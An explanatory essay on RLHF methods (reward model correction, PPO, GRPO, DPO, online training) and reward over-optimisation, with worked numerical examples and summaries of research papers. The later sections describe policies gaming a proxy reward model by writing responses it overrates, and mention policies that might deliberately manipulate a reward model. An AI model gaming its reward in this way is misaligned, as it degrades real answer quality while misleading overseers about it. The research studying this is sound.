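Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more data of the same kind won't necessarily solve the problem. They argue that the reward model minimises its average loss on pairs written by the SFT model, whereas training the policy requires a reward model with a low loss on pairs written by the policy itself. The two goals coincide only until training changes the policy. No reward model can reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting one involves compromises, and the best compromise for the SFT model's responses generally won't be the best one for the policy's. Even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's responses would lead only to the best compromise for those responses.

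So even with unlimited data and unlimited reinforcement learning, RLHF is not guaranteed to find the best policy. This result would not apply to a reward model flexible enough to match human judgement everywhere. The result also explains how the reward can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

### Repairing the reward model

The direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's new responses, as Anthropic did when it gave its crowdworkers fresh models roughly every week. That takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. The weight of a comparison is

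w = [π_now(winner | x) × π_now(loser | x)] / [π_SFT(winner | x) × π_SFT(loser | x)]

where π_now is the current policy and π_SFT is the SFT model. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the comparison counts one and a half times. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons in the usual way, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
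2. Calculate the weights, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with each loss multiplied by its weight.
3. Continue training the policy against the new reward model. Standard RLHF penalises drift from the SFT model, but here the penalty applies to drift from the policy at the end of the previous round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The researchers tested this on summarisation and on a chatbot task with short responses. A large reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response.

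| Model and task | SFT only | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but those on the chatbot task are only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and did the final judging, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. No human raters took part, and most results come from a single run.

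It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. If the policy has become 10% more likely to write each token of a 50-token response, it is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely to write the whole response. A comparison between two such responses gets a weight of about 13,800. A few comparisons could outweigh all the others, so the researchers reduced the differences between weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. That turns 13,800 into 1.01, which is almost the same as not weighting the comparisons.

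The paper also tested parts of the method separately, using single runs on summaries. Standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time, and the full method with three rounds won 71.7%. Changing the drift penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The theory behind reweighting is sound, but these experiments offer only modest evidence that it helps in practice.

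Another approach is to look for the reward model's mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a language model tuned to write responses people prefer. At each step, they consider its most likely next tokens and favour those that lower the reward model's score, to get good responses with low scores. They do the reverse with a model trained on flipped preferences, to get bad responses with high scores. They then add the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly to its training data, with the correct ranking. No person checks these rankings, so the method relies on the first model still writing good responses, and the second still writing bad ones, when their tokens are chosen this way.

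This added about 10% to the training data, taking one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. On average, the retrained reward models performed better on test responses that Pathmanathan and Huang had altered by padding them, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the retrained models made three more mistakes on the first and nine more on the second.

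## How is the language model trained to score higher?

RLHF rewards the policy for high scores from the reward model and penalises it for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards whatever outputs the reward model rates highest, however strange.

### The objective

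For each prompt x, training tries to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over responses y that the policy writes, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the KL divergence, the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A response that the policy is 20 times as likely to write as the reference model adds log 20, or about 3.0, to that average.

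The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from its starting point. Lambert explains that a large β keeps the policy close to that point, while a small one lets it move further away to increase its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

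### The best possible policy

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define a new set of probabilities

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

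objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. Under π*, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose there are only three possible responses:

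| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and C's probability is close to 1.

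The average reward is 0.70 under the reference model, 1.35 under the best policy for β = 1 and 1.97 under the best policy for β = 0.25. A policy that always wrote C would have an average reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log (1 / 0.2) = 1.61. With β = 1, its objective would therefore be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 for the unchanged reference model.

In practice, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*). When raters disagree, a β this small can make the policy favor the majority's choice far more often than the raters do, even if the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly. In the earlier example, 60 out of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, so Bradley–Terry gives the blunt answer a reward lead of log (60 / 40), or 0.41. If the reference model writes each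 answer half the time, the best policy with β = 1 is blunt 60% of the time, the same as the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy is blunt 98% of the time.

We can't calculate the best policy directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens. The algorithms below approximate π* without computing Z.

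### Proximal policy optimisation, step by step

A language model picks one token or another, with nothing in between, so developers can't trace the reward back through those choices with ordinary calculus. Policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), get around this by trial and error. PPO works in six steps:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the system records the probability of every token.
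2. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished response and gives it a score, say 1.8.
3. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The penalty is β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write this response and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.5.
4. **Estimate the advantage.** Another model, the value network, predicts how much reward the policy will earn from a given point in the text. If it predicted 1.1, the response did 0.4 better than expected, and 0.4 is its advantage.
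5. **Clip.** PPO caps the benefit of changing any token's probability by more than a set fraction, often around 20%, from its value in step 1.
6. **Update.** Training adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also adjusts the value network to predict better. After a few such updates on the same batch, the policy writes new responses and the cycle starts again.

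If a policy's responses all scored between 1 and 2, training without step 4 would push it towards every response it tried, and it would learn only from differences in how hard each push was. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that subtracting an expected reward makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

The clipping rule takes a little more explaining. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and let A be the advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

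min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" forces ρ into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and A = 0.4. At ρ = 1.2 the expression equals 0.48, and at ρ = 1.3 it is still 0.48, so nothing is gained by raising the probability further. Now suppose the advantage is −0.4, but the token's probability has risen anyway, to ρ = 1.3. The expression is −0.52, lower than the clipped value of −0.48, so the rule leaves the full penalty in place and training can push the probability back down.

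Clipping restrains how far the policy moves on one batch, but small moves over hundreds of batches can add up to a very different model. The KL penalty restrains the policy's total distance from the reference model.

PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that the value network requires extra computation and that PPO is sensitive to its settings. Much of the later work on algorithms aims to eliminate some of these components.

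### What GRPO removes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value network. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expected reward:

advantage of response i = its reward − the group's average reward

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, subtracting the average of 1 gives advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. Many versions also divide these by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO keeps the rest of PPO, including the clipping and usually a KL penalty. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer, and GRPO has become especially popular with checking programs, including for security tasks.

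GRPO's saving comes with drawbacks. PPO's value network can, at least in principle, distinguish a promising opening from a bad ending, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO also needs a group of responses for each prompt, and the policy learns nothing from a group if every response gets the same reward. This happens often when answers are graded only as right or wrong. In one experiment in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training skipped about half of the mathematics problems in each batch because the attempts at each were all right or all wrong.

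Some details of GRPO are also unsettled, despite its popularity. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a loss that divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Lanchantin and colleagues found training less stable with this division and left it out. They also point out that the proof that PPO can safely reuse slightly old responses relies on a separate advantage for each token. Since GRPO has only one advantage per response, they had the policy generate new responses after every update.

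### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the value network, the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the equation above that expresses the reward through the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z is still impossible to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer one response to another then depends only on the best policy and the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* puts the policy being trained in place of π* and fits it directly to the recorded comparisons:

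loss = −log σ(β log [π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)] − β log [π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)])

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β log [π / π_ref] as the score. The three-response example confirms that this score preserves the difference between rewards. With β = 1, response C's score is log (0.529 / 0.2) = 0.97 and response A's is log (0.179 / 0.5) = −1.03. The scores differ by 2, as do the rewards.

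When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response scores 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of a winner and halves that of the loser. The gap between their scores becomes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, the predicted chance that people prefer the winner rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. As with a reward model, pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. Rafailov and his co-authors found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

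DPO needs only a fixed dataset of comparisons, the policy and the reference model, and its training looks much like supervised fine-tuning. But the claim that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF depends on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences being correct, and on having enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere that matters. A real dataset covers only a few responses per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how much the expected reward rises when DPO's loss falls.

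### What fixed comparisons leave out

DPO's loss depends on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. In the example above, the winner's probability doubled and the loser's halved, a relative change of 4. The loss would have been the same if the winner's probability had halved and the loser's had fallen to an eighth of its original value, but the policy would have become less likely to write either response. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, which may be ones that nobody has judged. PPO and GRPO would soon sample and score some of those responses, but DPO does not sample or score new responses during training.

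*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that preference data usually comes from an older version of the model or from another model, and that the policy's own text looks less and less like this data as training proceeds. *Direct Preference Optimization* had already suggested a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the model on the winning responses first and use the result as the reference model. This makes the starting point fit the data better, but the policy still moves away from the data afterwards.

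Kim and colleagues worked out how much this should matter. Their analysis uses coverage, which is roughly how well a model's sampled responses represent those the ideal policy would write. If coverage is poor, most comparisons are uninformative. An offline learner samples only from the initial model, so its coverage never improves, and it needs about 100 times as many comparisons to cut its error to a tenth. An online learner uses its first batch to get a little closer to the ideal policy, so its second batch has better coverage, and so on. The number of extra comparisons needed because of poor initial coverage then grows only with the logarithm of the target precision. The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy, preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, and a judge who labels each new batch according to the true preferences. Real online training almost never has such a judge.

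Online DPO creates new preference pairs during training. At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for the DPO loss. Unlike standard DPO, it needs a reward model, but it still needs no value network. The scores for the new responses still depend on the older human judgements used to train the reward model.

Kim and colleagues show that updating the reference model along with the policy changes the goal of training. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward / β) again, so four rounds with β = 1 produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.25. In the three-response example, C's probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.53 after the first round and 0.972 after the fourth, and with enough rounds the policy would almost always give C. They tested REBEL, an algorithm that penalises drift from the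 previous round's policy. Its win rate on a chat benchmark peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version corrected for this effect reached 44.1%. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

### How much new responses help

In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. More recent comparisons favour methods that keep sampling new responses from the model during training.

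The most useful study is by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, because they varied how often the model that generates the responses is updated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on 1,000 real user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. In the online runs, the latest policy generated them. In the intermediate runs, the researchers updated the model that generated responses to the latest policy every 5, 10 or 100 training steps.

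| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | not run | not run |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer updated every 5 steps | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

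Math500 gives the percentage of problems solved. The other two columns are scores on chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 judging AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard.

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every evaluation but fell well short of the methods that used new responses. Once the responses were reasonably fresh, the choice of algorithm mattered much less. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval and lost to it on Arena-Hard, and their difference on mathematics was within the margin of error. On mathematics, updating the model that writes the responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. This is useful because many machines can write responses in parallel between updates. On user requests, however, the researchers found training too unstable with 100 steps between updates.

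No people judged the responses, so the chat scores measure how highly one automatic judge rates a policy trained on another, and the two may share biases. Responses to user requests grew longer during online training because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. In the mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next token became far more predictable, which leaves less variety for later training.

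Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gap between online and offline training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on a public set of prompts, again with a reward model supplying the labels. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.0%. Offline training, with three passes over a fixed set of pairs, raised it to 41.3%. Online training, with three rounds of new responses, gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, finishing about four points ahead. Lanchantin and colleagues, who found a 30-point gap on the same benchmark, renewed the responses far more often and went over a small set of prompts dozens of times, which may explain much of the difference. We can be fairly confident that new responses help, but not about how much they would help in another setting.

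The choice of algorithm may also matter less than papers proposing new ones imply. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code and data for each method. With 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. Li then ran the original DPO and 19 variants five times each. No variant was significantly better than the original, and SimPO, which drops the reference model, was 11.5 points worse. With 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first.

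I would not choose an algorithm on the strength of these rankings.

The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when its answers had to be in the expected format and 62.9% when they didn't, so the test partly measures whether a model follows the format. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five main methods scored within 0.54 points of one another with 1.5-billion-parameter models. Li also had no results for the GRPO variants on the two larger models, where the ranking of the other methods changed.

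Offline training still makes sense when each new attempt takes a lot of work. A research agent, for example, may have to run many searches and read many pages to produce one report. To avoid repeating that work throughout training, *OffSeeker* (2026) had a fine-tuned agent attempt each task several times in advance, and a model scored the attempts. The paper then paired each of the best two attempts with each of the worst two, which gave four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all, for ordinary DPO.

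### What recent training recipes use

Developers now tend to combine these methods. In Lambert's account of published recipes, Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, relied much more on reinforcement learning:

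1. The developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems with checkable answers until the results stopped improving.
3. They had the model write many responses, kept the good ones, and used about 800,000 of them for another round of supervised fine-tuning. About three quarters were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests.
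4. They finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, using reward models trained on preferences for the latter.

Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues suggest why the last stage mixes the two kinds of reward. When they trained the model only on user requests, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained it on both kinds of task together, it scored 57.3 on Math500. It also scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 after training on user requests alone.

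Several 2026 recipes add a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train a specialist model for each area, such as coding or mathematics, using supervised fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning. A single student model then generates its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The mathematics is close to that of RLHF, where maximising the objective means reducing the KL divergence from an ideal policy that nobody can compute. In distillation, a specialist replaces the ideal policy, and its probabilities can be computed for every token.

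According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model whose technical report described this process in its current form. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Other laboratories don't use this process. The developers of leading closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training recipes.

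## Why does pushing the score higher eventually make answers worse?

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if the reward model scores it highly, whether or not it deserves the score. Early in training, most of the gain in score reflects better answers, because good responses tend to score well. Later, the policy gains mostly by writing responses that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call the training score the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want.

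The three-response example from the previous section shows how this happens. Responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.2, so the reward model scores A and B correctly but badly overrates C.

| Policy | KL from reference | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
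| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.97 | 0.22 |

With β = 1, the policy has moved probability away from A, the worst response, which improves true quality even though much of that probability went to C. With β = 0.25, C has also displaced B, the only good response. True quality peaks at β ≈ 1.24, and once β falls below about 0.55 the policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy reward keeps rising smoothly as β falls past both points. The reward model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy would look respectable on a benchmark.

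### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Testing this in a real language model requires a trustworthy measure of quality throughout many training runs, and paying people to provide it would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

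They optimised in two ways: best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks one of n responses, and PPO, usually with no KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curves, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

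Here a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers fitted both to the data, with different values for each method and each proxy. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola with its peak at d = a / 2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2 (a KL of 4) and return to its starting level at d = 4.

The KL of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1) / n, so a KL of 4 corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL is about 6. It then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the very start, and the researchers don't expect it to hold there.

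The two numbers roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the gold reward does. Picking responses with high proxy rewards selects equally for good responses and lucky noise, so only half of any increase in the proxy reward is real. This kind of error makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, as with the reward model that added 0.01 per word and ended up favouring 600-word answers. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of error is mostly responsible for b.

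The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies. With reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b shrank steadily as the proxies grew. This suggests that the main advantage of larger proxies was that they were harder to exploit. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

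A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow these curves.

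The curves are averages over many prompts, and those for individual prompts are much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that scored highest out of 10 under a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. A pothole is a decent answer, so even heavy optimisation can sometimes select a good response by chance.

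The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. The gold model shares its architecture with the proxies, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which would not show up as a gap between their scores. The experiment also can't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. The gold measure was how often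 GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β was low enough to let the policy move a long way, the policy often performed best after only a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of the first pass. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

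The reinforcement learning formula from the gold-reward experiments fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the hump than for any particular equation describing it.

The cause in DPO is somewhat different from the one in RLHF. DPO's loss does little to constrain responses outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two comparisons, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of those two responses by the same factor. Splitting all the probability equally between them satisfies this, and so does giving almost all of it to the third response, which nobody judged. In a small simulated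 task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

A policy trained with DPO often becomes less likely to write even the winning responses in its dataset. Some loss of probability seems to be a normal part of improvement, because the win rate at first rose as those probabilities fell and declined only after they had fallen further.

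### How much optimisation can a given amount of data support?

If quality peaks at some KL, developers would like to know where the peak is before they start. It should depend on how many comparisons they have, since a reward model trained on more of them should stay reliable for longer. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Much later work took the reward model as given and studied only the KL. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for both together. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

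√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The argument behind the law treats post-training as a selection problem. Each response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The starting policy's choices don't depend on these rewards, so its expected reward is the mean of the curve. Two separate upper limits then apply to any trained policy.

The first limit comes from the KL divergence, K. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to at most K / t + tσ² / 2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K) / σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So a policy that stays close to its starting point can improve by only a limited amount, even with perfect knowledge of which responses are good.

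The number of comparisons sets the second ceiling. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so their expected quality is average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log m) above average. If only a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the number of useful responses drops to about 2pM, and the ceiling becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). In one constructed case, the policy gets within a factor of about √2 of these ceilings when the budgets are large. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

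Because of the logarithm, quality improves slowly with more data. Ignoring p, doubling the data ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The law also gives developers a rule of thumb that ten times as much data justifies increasing the KL by at most about log 10, or 2.3. A smaller increase forgoes some improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation for no expected benefit.

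To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real users, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The largest dataset had all 300,000 comparisons. They made smaller datasets by removing whole prompts, down to 600 comparisons from two prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, tried many values of n in best-of-n sampling, and recorded the highest gold reward.

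For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A curve based on √M explained only 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fit marginally better for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better, but only when the labels were noise-free.

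The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but those figures apply only to the noise-free tests. With noisy labels, which are closer to what human raters produce, the fits were between 94.7% and 96.3%. These are still very good, though each curve was fitted to only ten points using two adjustable numbers.

The law implies that a safe KL is not a fixed property of a model or an algorithm, though it is often treated as one. It doesn't replace the earlier curves, because it predicts no decline. The theory assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the data, so once the data runs out, further optimisation neither helps nor harms. Real reward models don't use data that well. The experiments also tested the law's prediction about data much more thoroughly than its prediction about the two budgets together. They added data by adding prompts, so they don't show what happens when developers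 collect more comparisons on existing prompts.

None of the tests involved reinforcement learning or human labels. Besides best-of-n, the researchers reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses by exp(reward / β), which imitates the ideal result of RLHF without training a policy. A policy in training can write responses that the starting model would almost never write, and reward models tend to fail on those responses.

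### Why the KL penalty only limits the damage

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but doesn't affect whether the move improves its answers. In the three-response example, the best policy for β = 1 has a KL of 0.32 and a true quality of 0.40. If the reward model had been accurate, a policy with the same KL could have reached a true quality of 0.71 by giving most of its probability to B. With the faulty rewards, no value of β produces that policy.

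Gao and colleagues found something similar when they added a KL penalty to PPO. The penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but didn't change the gold reward at any given KL, so it acted like early stopping. It also let the proxy reward climb higher at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

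Stopping the drift still helps a lot. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied but doesn't tie it to a reference model. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the entropy bonus over-optimised and failed to beat the SFT model, even with very small training steps. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable with steps ten times larger. The difference was large, though each setting had only one run.

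For some reward models, though, even a tiny KL would offer no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and examines how often very large errors occur. Extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls if the distribution is heavy-tailed, and at least as fast as some exponential curve if it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

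Suppose a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally writes a response with an extremely high score. The chance that the reference model writes a response scoring at least s is 1 / s² in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−s) in the light-tailed case.

| Score of the absurd response | How often the policy writes it | Gain in average reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
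| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 | about 10 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward at an ever smaller KL by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. Its reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while it stays arbitrarily close to the reference model. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so its true quality hardly changes. With a light tail, the same extra reward still requires a KL of about 10.

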